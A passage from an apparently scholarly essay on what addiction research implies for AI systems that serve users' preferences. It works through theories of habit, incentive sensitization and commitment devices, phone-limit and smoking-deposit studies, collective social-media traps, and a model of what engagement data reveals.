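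On this account, the app user's request at noon and her session at 11:30 p.m. come from different interests that prevail at different times, and neither represents everything she wants. An AI that enforces the lock serves the noon interest, and one that serves the feed serves the late-night interest. An AI could also help her find a compromise between them. It might show her at 11 p.m. how her last thirty nights went, so that she sees tonight as one of a series, or offer a ten-minute delay that she could tolerate at both times.

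But Ainslie is not neutral between the interests. He describes temptations as smaller, sooner rewards and the alternatives as larger, later ones, and he measures their size at zero delay. Like Evans and colleagues, he therefore sides with her preference at noon when he calls addiction self-defeating. Without that measure, his theory would describe the bargaining but give no basis for judging which outcome was better for her.

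### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should not aim to match anyone's preferences. Preferences change, and people can adapt theirs to an addictive environment. The resulting preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an AI has no obvious reason to favor them. An AI that optimizes for current preferences may also change them. Averaging a person's preferences over the stages of their life would require someone to decide how much each stage counts. Economists who look for a rational agent inside the person face a similar problem.

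They propose that an AI follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should agree on. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.

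Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. When companies train chatbots on human ratings, they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether the raters personally want it, so the ratings are evidence of how well the answer meets a standard.

This approach settles some questions about the app user without a theory of her true preference. A human assistant who agreed at noon to keep her off the app would be doing a bad job if he sent her an enticing video at 11:25 that night, whether she is best described as misled by cues or as valuing both sleep and the feed. He would also be doing a bad job if he hid her phone without her agreement.

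It is less clear what a good assistant does once she has tapped past the reminder. If her values take priority over her immediate requests, the assistant has to know whether she values sleep or the friends she talks to at night more, which brings back the original problem. The role is also open to dispute. A company might say that its feed is an entertainer, not an assistant, and that a good entertainer keeps the audience watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let everyone with a stake negotiate the standard, so users would have a say in whether to accept that description.

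### Cases that seem clear

The main objection to this view is that in some cases of addiction, what the person wants seems clear. Suppose a man with emphysema has tried to quit eleven times, has paid for two clinics, and cries as he lights his next cigarette. Hardly anyone would say that he values smoking and quitting equally, and nobody would say that he secretly wants to smoke on good days and is choosing badly. If people can tell what he wants, he must have a preference for them to recognize.

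Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to human observers too. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions not drawn from observation. The experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest one such assumption. The researchers showed 120 people someone who seemed to prefer the café and then either stopped for donuts or took the long way round. The highest-rated explanations were that the person had given in to temptation or was avoiding it. Another post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, adds that people attribute preferences to others not only to predict what they will do but also to satisfy those preferences.

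This reply explains why the case seems clear, but it gives no reason to doubt the verdict. The assumption that people do not systematically pursue what they hate is about as safe as any about human beings, and an AI without it would be dangerous. A designer can build in this assumption and still help the man with emphysema quit.

Shared assumptions can still be wrong, as they were when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder. They also give less guidance about the app user. Sensible people disagree about whether forty minutes of scrolling at bedtime is a lapse or a small pleasure that means some lost sleep. A designer who treats it as either one is adding an assumption that many users would reject, and should tell users about that assumption and let them change it.

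## Does addictive choice come from a different system than reflection?

A designer who would rather not rely on such assumptions might turn to neuroscience. Suppose the app user's noon request comes from planning, but she opens the app at 11:30 at night out of habit, whether or not she still wants what is on it. The late session would then be poor evidence of what she wants, and the designer could follow the noon request without judging how anyone should spend an evening. The habit theory of addiction describes drug use in roughly this way. It holds that people first take a drug for its effects, but after enough repetition a familiar cue triggers drug use without any thought of those effects.

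### Two ways to look for a habit

The two-step task is a computer game designed to separate model-based from model-free choice. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025) used a version in which the player first picks one of two spaceships. For example, the blue ship might fly to the red planet on 70 percent of trips and to the yellow planet on the other 30 percent, while the green ship has the opposite odds. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens and wins or loses points. Each alien's outcomes change gradually during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

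Now suppose the player takes the blue ship, lands on the yellow planet against the odds, and wins. A model-free player takes the blue ship again because it has just paid off. A model-based player wants to get back to the yellow planet and switches to the green ship. If the yellow planet's alien keeps paying one point and no other alien pays anything, the green ship earns 0.7 points a trip on average and the blue ship earns 0.3. The two players differ only after a rare trip:

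| Last trip | Result | Model-free player's next choice | Model-based player's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Same ship | Same ship |
| Common | Loss | Other ship | Other ship |
| Rare | Win | Same ship | Other ship |
| Rare | Loss | Other ship | Same ship |

Researchers have also adapted the devaluation test for people. In one version, smokers learn that one key earns points for tobacco and another earns points for chocolate. They then smoke until they have had enough and choose between the keys again, this time without seeing what they have won. As with the rats, a smoker who presses the tobacco key as often as before seems to be acting from habit.

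The two-step task is the weaker test of habit because a model-free player still responds to wins and losses, whereas a habit in the traditional sense does not depend on its outcome. Someone who has misunderstood how the spaceships work can also look model-free.

### Habit in rats and mice

The best evidence for the habit theory comes from rodents. In the 2020 review *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, the psychologist Lee Hogarth describes four studies in which animals learned one response for a drug and another for food. After the experimenters devalued each reward, the animals worked less for the food but kept working for the drug.

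Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, combined 17 comparisons from ten alcohol studies of 404 rats and mice. Devaluing a reward made animals respond less for it, but the drop was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.90) in those previously exposed to alcohol. The exposed animals still cut back somewhat, so alcohol had weakened their goal-directed control without abolishing it. Most of these studies tested responses for food or sweet drinks, and Hogarth asks how a habit of seeking food would make an animal dependent on a drug.

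Habit also does not reliably predict which animals will show signs of addiction. Giannone and colleagues describe a study in which 5 of 47 rats developed a severe pattern of drinking but were no more habitual than the others. In another study, 7 of 24 rats kept seeking or drinking alcohol despite shocks or a bitter taste. Six of those seven had earlier shown habitual responding, but most of the habitual rats never became compulsive drinkers.

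Hogarth doubts that we can learn much about people from these laboratory habits. Rats usually show them when they have only one lever to press. With two levers for different rewards, rats generally remain goal-directed, and people nearly always have alternatives. The habits also disappear as soon as pressing the lever delivers the devalued reward again, which is the normal situation for someone who uses a drug.

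This last point applies less to the app user. Her stored value for opening the app would fall only if the feed disappointed her when she opened it. If she enjoys the feed at the time but suffers the next morning, using it every night could maintain the habit.

### Habit in people

Hogarth found 11 devaluation tests in people who used drugs, and eight did not support the habit theory. In the other three, the drug users or the more dependent among them kept choosing the devalued outcome more than others did. But they also knew less about how the task worked, such as which response went with which signal, and Hogarth suspects they had not engaged with it.

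Researchers claimed support for habit theory from four of nine two-step tests. In one of these, the difference between people with alcohol dependence and others was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how quickly participants processed information. Hogarth thinks poor engagement with the task might explain the other three as well, but this is a guess, because none of the nine tests measured whether participants understood the rules.

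The result is inconsistent across studies of alcohol use disorder. Giannone and colleagues report that 26 people with the disorder were less model-based than 26 people without it, but a later study by some of the same researchers, with 90 patients and 96 people without the disorder, found no overall difference. In a devaluation study, researchers gave one of two snacks a bitter taste and showed participants a video of it infested with worms. The 38 participants with alcohol use disorder shifted their choices away from that snack, just as the 22 without it did.

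One reason for these weak results may be that laboratories struggle to create habits in anyone. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues could find only one study, with 31 participants, in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. Their own five attempts to produce the effect all failed, including two attempts to replicate that study. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, but the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the now useless pedal.

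These failures weaken the evidence against the habit theory as well as the evidence for it. The app user has opened the app at bedtime hundreds of times. If the available tests can't detect the effect of a few dozen or even a few hundred repetitions, they could also miss a habit that took years to form.

Gambling is a useful comparison because it involves no drug. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026), in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, found six studies that used the two-step task and none that used devaluation. In three, people with gambling problems were less model-based than others, but there was little sign that they were more model-free. In one of the other three, 30 regular slot-machine players took the test in a café and in a casino. They were more model-based in the casino, although the researchers had expected it to make them more habitual.

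Outside these tests, gambling can look more habitual. Sixty students who had never used a slot machine played 600 spins on a realistic one over three visits, and they came to play faster and vary their bets less. In a survey of 180 students, those who said gambling felt more automatic reported more gambling a month later, even after the researchers accounted for their intentions. Among more than 3,000 online gamblers, disruptive features such as pop-up messages worked less well on those who gambled more regularly. A reminder at 11 p.m. may likewise be least effective for the people who open the app most predictably. But frequent use can have many causes, and none of these studies tested whether people would continue after the outcome had lost its value.

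### Taking a drug to feel better

Hogarth argues instead that addicted people take drugs in pursuit of a goal, and that distress makes the goal seem much more valuable. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food, then smoked until they wanted no more. The researchers then put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. Those in the good mood chose tobacco less than before, as people pursuing a goal should once they have satisfied it. Those whose mood worsened chose it more, even though they had just smoked. In a second experiment, drinkers read a gloomy or a cheerful statement before each choice between alcohol and food. People who said they drank to cope chose alcohol more often after gloomy statements.

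The participants received no rewards during these tests, so new experience could not have updated a stored value. Their choices seem to have followed what they expected tobacco or alcohol to do for them in their current mood. The app user could be similar. If she opens the feed at 11:30 because she is lonely and expects it to help, she is planning, with relief as the goal.

Hogarth explains persistence despite harm in the same way. Some rats keep taking a drug even when it brings electric shocks, and many researchers interpret this as compulsion, meaning that punishment no longer affects the behavior. But in 11 of 15 studies, the rats that persisted also valued the drug more on a separate measure, such as how hard they would work for it. They may have minded the shocks as much as other rats did and still considered the drug worth it. Similarly, among 127 student drinkers, those with more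 symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol over food more often, but a delay or a larger food reward reduced their choice of alcohol as much as it did for the others. In at least one contrary result, students with a family history of alcoholism cut back less than others when they imagined having responsibilities the next day.

Distress does not explain every severe addiction either. Hogarth cites four studies in which a bad mood or stress increased the motivation to drink more strongly in people who were more dependent on alcohol, and nine that did not find this difference. The effect is more closely tied to psychiatric symptoms and drinking to cope than to dependence. So his account fits someone who drinks when miserable better than someone who drinks heavily in every mood.

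### Planning and the wish to drink less

Even if addicted people can plan as well as others, planning may affect whether they do what they intend. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 67 people with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. After playing the spaceship game, participants reported by phone for up to 359 days. Every eight days they said whether they intended to drink less than usual, and every two days they recorded what they had drunk.

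Players who made more model-based choices drank less on days when they intended to cut down. Estimated intake on those days was 2.5 grams of alcohol for someone with the group's highest model-based score and 8.4 grams for someone with the lowest, though the second estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.4). The interaction between intention and model-based choice was −1.06 on a logarithmic scale (interval −1.71 to −0.42), and it remained after the researchers accounted for reasoning, working memory and other mental abilities. The difference came mainly from days without any alcohol, so the more model-based players seem to have been better at abstaining rather than at stopping after one drink.

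The same scores did not predict how severe someone's disorder was or how often they intended to drink less. This is some evidence against the idea that the wish to quit comes from the planning system, because better planners should then form that wish more often. Planning seems instead to have helped people act on their intention to drink less. The study was observational and did not include people without the disorder, so it can't show that improving someone's planning would help them drink less.

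### Automatic responses that use a model

Equating reflection with model-based control also assumes that automatic responses are model-free. Muehlhauser's suggestion that an AI might keep the model-based system's output and discard the rest depends on something like this assumption. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) tested it in three experiments with 2,572 people.

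Earlier studies seemed to support the idea that automatic preferences come from a different system than reflection. People learned that choosing one invented social group led to a certain shape and then a gain, while choosing another group led to a different shape and then a loss. When the shapes swapped outcomes, people understood the change but still automatically preferred the first group. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated this with 751 people and found that participants had also come to see the first group as morally better, and that swapping the outcomes did not change that judgment. A model-based evaluation would therefore still have favored the first group, so the earlier results could not rule out that the automatic preference was model-based.

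The second experiment replaced the groups with objects that nobody would judge morally. In a game called Oink Fest, 989 people tried to grow a piglet by fueling a machine with pinecones or seeds. One fuel made the machine dispense food and the other water, and only one of those two products made the piglet grow. After 20 rounds, some players learned that food and water had swapped effects. Others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Either way, the fuel that had been useful was now the wrong choice, but players had not used it since the change, so any value they had stored for it should have stayed the same.

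Melnikoff and Kurdi measured automatic preferences by testing how quickly people sort things together with good or bad words. The preference for the old fuel was 0.38 among players whose game had not changed and 0.21 or 0.22 among the others, a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation. The third experiment used a different measure, based on feelings that an object sets off automatically, and found a preference of 0.21 without a change and only 0.03 after either kind of change. When asked directly, players still preferred the old fuel, though less strongly than before. The new information had changed their automatic preferences at least as much as their considered ones.

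The experiments measured evaluations rather than actions, and people had held these preferences about pinecones and seeds for only a few minutes. A response to a phone that someone has checked for ten years may be much harder to change. Still, if the app user feels an immediate pull toward the feed, its speed doesn't show that it comes from an outdated stored value. She might have valued opening the app, without deliberating, because she had just seen that a friend was online. An AI would therefore keep some of her impulses if it kept every model-based response, and would lose some good judgments about her situation if it discarded every automatic one.

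### How far the evidence for "wanting" reaches

Incentive sensitization theory attributes addiction to the pull of cues, so it can be true even if addicted people are no more driven by habit than anyone else. Robinson and Berridge developed it partly because older theories, in which people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, left important facts unexplained. Nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

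There is strong animal evidence that repeated doses of stimulants increase dopamine release, both in living animals and in slices of brain tissue. Robinson and Berridge at first saw no connection with addiction because they shared the common belief that dopamine produced pleasure, which implied that sensitized users should enjoy their drugs more and more. Evidence against that belief includes what they call "wanting what hurts", in which researchers change the brain to create an intense attraction to something that gives only pain.

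This pull can change with the body's needs, so it is not simply a crude habit. In the salt experiment, rats that suddenly needed salt engaged with the salt lever more than ten times as much as before. According to Dayan and Berridge, the rats found it almost as attractive as a lever that signaled sugar, and their response to the sugar lever did not change. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats' brains recomputed the salt lever's pull by combining the knowledge that it signaled salt with the body's new need. In this respect, "wanting" may adapt faster than planning. A rat that plans by remembering how salt tasted has only unpleasant memories to go on, and may have to taste it again before changing course.

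A later model, *Reward Bases*, explains the same reversal without planning. In this model, the brain keeps separate values for different kinds of reward and weights them by current need. Under either explanation, the pull reflects the animal's current state, so the app user's craving at 11:30 may depend on how tired or lonely she is that evening.

Evidence from people is less consistent. Robinson and Berridge cite research in which drug-induced sensitization lasted long after people had stopped taking the drug. But Hogarth reports that the strength of people's reactions to drug cues is not reliably related to how dependent they are. Giannone and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which the ventral striatum, a region closely associated with "wanting", responded less to alcohol cues in heavy drinkers than in social drinkers. A simple version of the theory would predict a stronger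 response in heavy drinkers.

Gambling cues have had clearer effects. In a study that van Timmeren and Clark review, people decided whether to accept coin flips with stakes such as winning €32 or losing €11. The 30 participants with gambling disorder accepted more of these bets when gambling images appeared in the background, and the images affected them more than they did a comparison group of 30. This fits incentive salience, but the images might also have changed how participants judged the bets.

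Evidence from Parkinson's disease is closer to an experiment. The disease destroys dopamine cells, and doctors treat it with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate its effects. Some patients then begin to take far more of the medication than they need, or to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Doctors prescribe the drugs for movement problems, so these patients probably didn't take them because they already wanted to gamble. Their behavior is good evidence that changing dopamine can change what a person pursues. But most patients don't develop these problems, and a new compulsion to gamble doesn't by itself show that the person gets no pleasure from it.

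Robinson and Berridge accept that susceptibility varies greatly with genes, sex, hormones, past stress and the setting in which someone takes a drug. They also say only that incentive sensitization may play a role in behavioral addictions. In their 2026 paper, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, they answer yes but acknowledge that this is controversial, because some researchers argue that opioid use does not require the dopamine systems central to the theory. An AI therefore can't conclude from someone's heavy use that "wanting" has outgrown "liking". The evidence is even weaker for social media, since the TikTok users who felt addicted enjoyed the app more than others did and showed no clear sign of "wanting" it more.

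### Between choice and compulsion

Holton and Berridge use incentive sensitization to defend a position between the views that addiction is ordinary choice and that it is compulsion. Ordinary desires usually respond to beliefs, so someone who learns that a dish will make her ill tends to lose her appetite for it. A sensitized craving can persist even when the person believes the drug will do her no good and give her little pleasure, which makes it a poor guide to what she thinks is worth having.

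But a craving doesn't directly move a person's limbs, as a reflex does. She still has to find the drug, buy it and take it, and she may be able to stop at each step. Holton and Berridge think that self-control often works through resolutions, which people keep by refusing to reconsider what they have already decided. This is difficult when a cue keeps reviving the craving, but failing to do it doesn't show that it was impossible. On this account, the app user may be responsible for opening the app and still have good reason to want the 11:25 notification turned off, because each notification prompts her to reconsider a decision she made at noon.

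The position depends on sensitization being present. If Hogarth is right about a particular drinker, her desire for alcohol does respond to her beliefs, including the belief that a drink will ease her misery. Changing that belief or easing the misery should then weaken the desire.

### What the brain evidence changes for the four views

Of these findings, Hogarth's give the revealed-preference view the most support. If addictive choices are usually goal-directed, they show what a person expects to be worth having in her current state, and a designer can't dismiss them as unrelated to what she wants. But the smokers who wanted more tobacco after their mood fell did not reveal how much they valued smoking in general. An engagement-optimizing system trained on their choices could detect that low mood increases use and score the increase as a benefit.

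Defenders of the reflective wish to quit can't show that it comes from one system and addictive choice from another, but their better arguments don't depend on that claim. A person can judge that relief tonight is not worth a ruined week even if she planned carefully to get that relief. The drinking study also gives these defenders some practical support, because people who intended to drink less sometimes did, and more so if they were good planners.

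If pleasure should decide which preferences an AI serves, it matters a great deal whether a person's "wanting" has separated from her "liking". If it has, her pursuit of the drug is poor evidence that it makes her life more pleasant. But if she uses the drug to escape distress, it may bring real relief, and a designer would have to compare that relief with the distress that follows.

Evidence that people's values change with mood and bodily state supports the view that a person has no single preference. A smoker can have enough tobacco by one measure and want more a few minutes later, though the cigarettes haven't changed. But this variation doesn't show that preferences in every mood deserve equal weight. People regularly put off large decisions until they are calmer, and most would want an adviser to let them.

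No discovery about the mechanism behind a choice could settle which of these views is right. Suppose a brain scan showed that the app user's noon request was a habit, a phrase she repeats whenever she yawns at lunch, and that she had carefully planned the late session. That would be a reason to ask her again. If she then explained how the lost sleep was harming her and made the same request, it would be strange to ignore it because it began as a habit.

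A brain scan of the craving also wouldn't distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one. An AI would still have to find out which of them wanted help to stop, and decide how much weight to give that wish.

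## Is the wish to quit stable, and will people give something up for it?

A user who tells an AI that she wants to stop may mean it, or she may be saying what she thinks she ought to say. Defenders of the choice view give such statements little weight because people lose nothing by making them. They would have to take the wish more seriously if people gave something up to be held to it, and kept doing so after their first resolve faded.

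### What a cost adds to a statement

Suppose the app user can pay $5 a month to lock the feed after 11 p.m. If she only wants to sound responsible, she can say for free that she should use her phone less. Paying makes sense if she expects that she would otherwise open the feed and would rather not. The payment is also a choice, so someone who trusts only choices can't dismiss it as talk. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have no reason to pay, but Gul and Pesendorfer's user might pay to avoid temptation.

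A refusal to pay is much harder to interpret. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each consider quitting smoking worth $1,000, and a bank offers them a contract that costs them $100 if they are still smoking in six months. Ana believes she has a 95 percent chance of quitting with or without the contract, so she would expect to lose $5 and gain nothing. Ben believes the contract would raise his chance from 5 to 10 percent, which is worth $50 to him, but he would expect to lose $90. Carla believes it would raise her chance from 20 to 50 percent, which is worth $300 to her, and she would expect to lose $50.

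All three have an equally strong wish to quit, but only Carla signs the contract. If Ana is overrating her willpower, she may need the contract as much as Carla does.

People can also sign up for a commitment by mistake or to please a researcher, so keeping one up for weeks is better evidence of a wish to quit than signing up once.

### Setting limits on a phone

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied 1,933 American adults over about three months in 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and tracked their screen time with an app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. At the start, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said they used them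 too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by about a third.

Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, compared with people not offered the money. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence that use is habit-forming. The result also counts against treating watch time as a measure of value, because people gave up more than a third of their time on the apps for $2.50 an hour.

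Separately, a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. In most cases they could not override a limit immediately, and any change to it took effect the next day. Although they weren't paid to use the tool, 89 percent at some point set limits below their usual use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

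Participants could remove the next day's limits on any day, but most did not, which suggests that their wish to use the apps less was more than a passing mood. However, they often extended their limits when they reached them. Use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day if the limits had always held, and these extensions were the main reason the actual reduction was smaller. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

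Participants also chose between keeping the tool for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep it, and 58 percent would give up some money. Only about one participant in 500, selected at random, had their choices carried out. The surveys had also guided people toward limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased use of the tool. Still, those who had said they wanted to cut down tended to value the tool more, as one would expect if they meant what they said.

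Participants with neither the payment nor the tool underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy. Participants also correctly predicted that the payment would have a lasting effect. Yet those who knew it was coming barely cut down beforehand, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Their response was about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who fully takes the habit into account. They understood the habit but mostly did not act on that knowledge, whereas the smokers Gruber and Kőszegi studied did cut down before a tax increase.

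### Where the 31 percent comes from

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The limit tool cut use by about 24 minutes a day in its first three weeks, and they assume that it removed all temptation. They then add the effect of habit. By their estimates, each extra minute of use leads to about half a minute more later, which leads to another quarter of a minute, and so on. The total is about twice the original 24 minutes.

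The estimate assumes that the limits people set in advance show what they want, so it gives their preferences at noon priority over their preferences at 11:30. The model also predicts that the tool's effect should grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment it shrank slightly. And people varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 26 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A designer who assumed that every user wanted to cut back by a third would be wrong about many of them.

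A defender of the choice view could also point out that, by the researchers' estimate, overuse costs the average person only about 22 cents a day, which is close to what participants would pay for the tool. The average user's wish to cut down therefore seems real but weak. In the model, however, the loss grows with the square of the overuse, so someone with three times as much overuse loses nine times as much.

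### Smokers who risk their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract with a larger penalty. They offered smokers a savings account where they could deposit their own money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed and forfeited it to charity if they failed.

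Only 11 percent of smokers accepted the offer. But the whole group that received it, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, the whole difference came from the 11 percent who accepted, which suggests that about 27 percent of them (3 divided by 11) quit because of the contract. The others either would have quit anyway or failed and lost their deposits.

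The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, when no deposit was at stake. If these smokers had abstained only to get their money back, they could have started again after the sixth month. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a commercial site that offers such contracts, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

The 89 percent who declined may have been content to smoke, or they may have reasoned as Ana or Ben did. The phone study shows how much take-up can depend on the offer. Only 5 percent of its participants were already using an app to limit their phone use, though more than half thought they used their phones too much. When the researchers offered a free tool and helped people set it up, most used it. An AI that relied on the 5 percent figure would have greatly underestimated how many people wanted limits.

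### Staying because everyone else stays

Some people who wish an app did not exist would still refuse a lock on their own phone because others would still be using the app, not because they lack willpower. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked what users would pay, or need to receive, to have all participating students at their university deactivate, including themselves.

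| Average user's answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody at the university used it. If she quit alone, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. She stays because quitting alone is worse, and she could make that choice even with perfect foresight and self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

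Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. On TikTok 33 percent mentioned addiction, and on Instagram 11 percent did. The two problems can therefore occur together, and one can worsen the other. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that one person's overuse can make a platform harder for others to leave, and that habit then leads those people to use it more.

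The dollar figures are less certain than the finding that some users are trapped. About half of the platforms' users declined to take part, and on Instagram those who declined were less likely to want a world without the platform (39 percent, against 57 percent of participants). The researchers had said they would carry out a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never recruited that many. Participants had put the chance of a deactivation at 45 percent on average, so many may have treated the question as partly hypothetical. But only 5 percent of people who answered the same questions about map apps wanted a world without them, so the answers don't seem to reflect a general dislike of technology.

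A lock on one person's phone can help with a self-control problem, but someone in a trap needs other people to stop too. If the app user stays up because her friends make their plans at midnight, a lock would leave her out of the plans. An agreement that everyone logs off at 11 could let her sleep without missing out. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) suggest group limits like this, and rules against features that penalize people for staying away. Some of these researchers have founded a company that organizes collective breaks from social media.

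Such agreements may be hard to keep, since each person may want everyone else to quit without quitting themselves. Researchers told TikTok users that they would ask all the other participating students to quit, but users still wanted an average of $39 to do so.

### People who call themselves addicted

Many people who want to use an app less say that they are addicted to it. In a 2025 study of American Instagram users, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared such statements with clinical signs of addiction. According to SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals*, 18 percent of 380 users at least partly agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent strongly agreed. Only 2 percent showed possible signs of addiction, which include craving, withdrawal and continued use despite serious harm.

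The share of people counted as addicted depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. In the phone study, 41 percent of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, on a scale that Allcott and colleagues adapted from existing questionnaires. Gunschera and colleagues warn that defining social media addiction by its resemblance to the symptoms of drug addiction risks treating normal behavior as an illness.

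The addiction label may do harm. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports that people who overestimate their addiction find self-control harder and feel more guilt. A Nature Asia press release (2025) adds that they blame themselves and the platform more. Someone who believes she is addicted may come to resemble Ben, who turns down help because he expects to fail.

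Anderson and Wood's findings don't show that people are wrong to want to cut down. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems, which is much broader than a clinical diagnosis. A user can have a strong habit, sincerely want less of it, and pay for a lock without having a disorder. If she tells an AI that she is addicted, this shows that she is unhappy with her use, but not how much control she has over it.

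### What would count as a stable wish

A stable wish should persist across moods. An AI could check this by asking the app user the same question when she is well rested, when she is lonely, and at the end of a late session. If she says at 12:10 a.m. that she still wants the lock tomorrow, her wish has lasted even while she was acting against it.

A person's wish to quit can be stable even if she fails to act on it. Cosmos Institute points out that addicts also have moments of resolve, as when they delete a dealer's number, and asks whether a person's higher-order wish reliably governs her behavior or only interrupts it. That is a reasonable test of how much control she has but a poor test of what she wants, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict always fails to abstain even though his wish to do so is fully stable.

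The user should also still want to quit when she is fully informed, which includes knowing whether coffee is keeping her awake, what she would miss if she logged off, and whether her friends would log off too. She can learn some of this only by trying it. After three weeks of being paid to use their phones less, participants in the phone study reported that the gap between their actual and ideal use had shrunk by about 9 percentage points. If they had badly missed the lost time, the payments would probably not have brought them closer to their ideal.

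Finally, she should be willing to give something up, in proportion to her means. A $100 deposit is trivial for one smoker and a week's food for another, so effort or waiting may be a fairer test than money. The sacrifice also has to get her what she wants. For example, a student who refuses a lock on her own phone might gladly pay for the whole campus to log off.

A wish can meet all of these conditions and still be a bad one to serve. The man who was ashamed of desiring other men might have wanted to change for decades, no matter what he learned about homosexuality, and might have paid for treatment. That would show that he was sincere, but not that he had any good reason to change.

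## Can engagement data tell a satisfied user from a trapped one?

A recommender system rarely has evidence as good as a deposit or a paid lock. It mostly has a record of what people opened and how long they stayed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of what a platform can learn from such a record. They assumed that the people running the platform care only about making users better off, so greed can't explain any failure in the model.

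They compare the platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that she loves chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

### One more item

The model divides each user into an impulsive system 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a system 2, which looks ahead and has a limited interest in the content. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. The content's moreishness, p, is the probability that an item is tempting enough for system 1 to take the next one automatically. An item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterward. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to the user if spent elsewhere.

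If q is 0.9, the user has a one-in-ten chance of losing interest after each item, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) = 10 items on average. Each of these items leaves her better off by v − W.

Once she has had enough, she leaves as soon as an item fails to tempt system 1. The chance that she takes at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she takes at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p), and each of them costs her W. Over the whole session,

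expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected utility is not negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Average session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
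| As moreish as she will accept | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 items | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 items | 20 |

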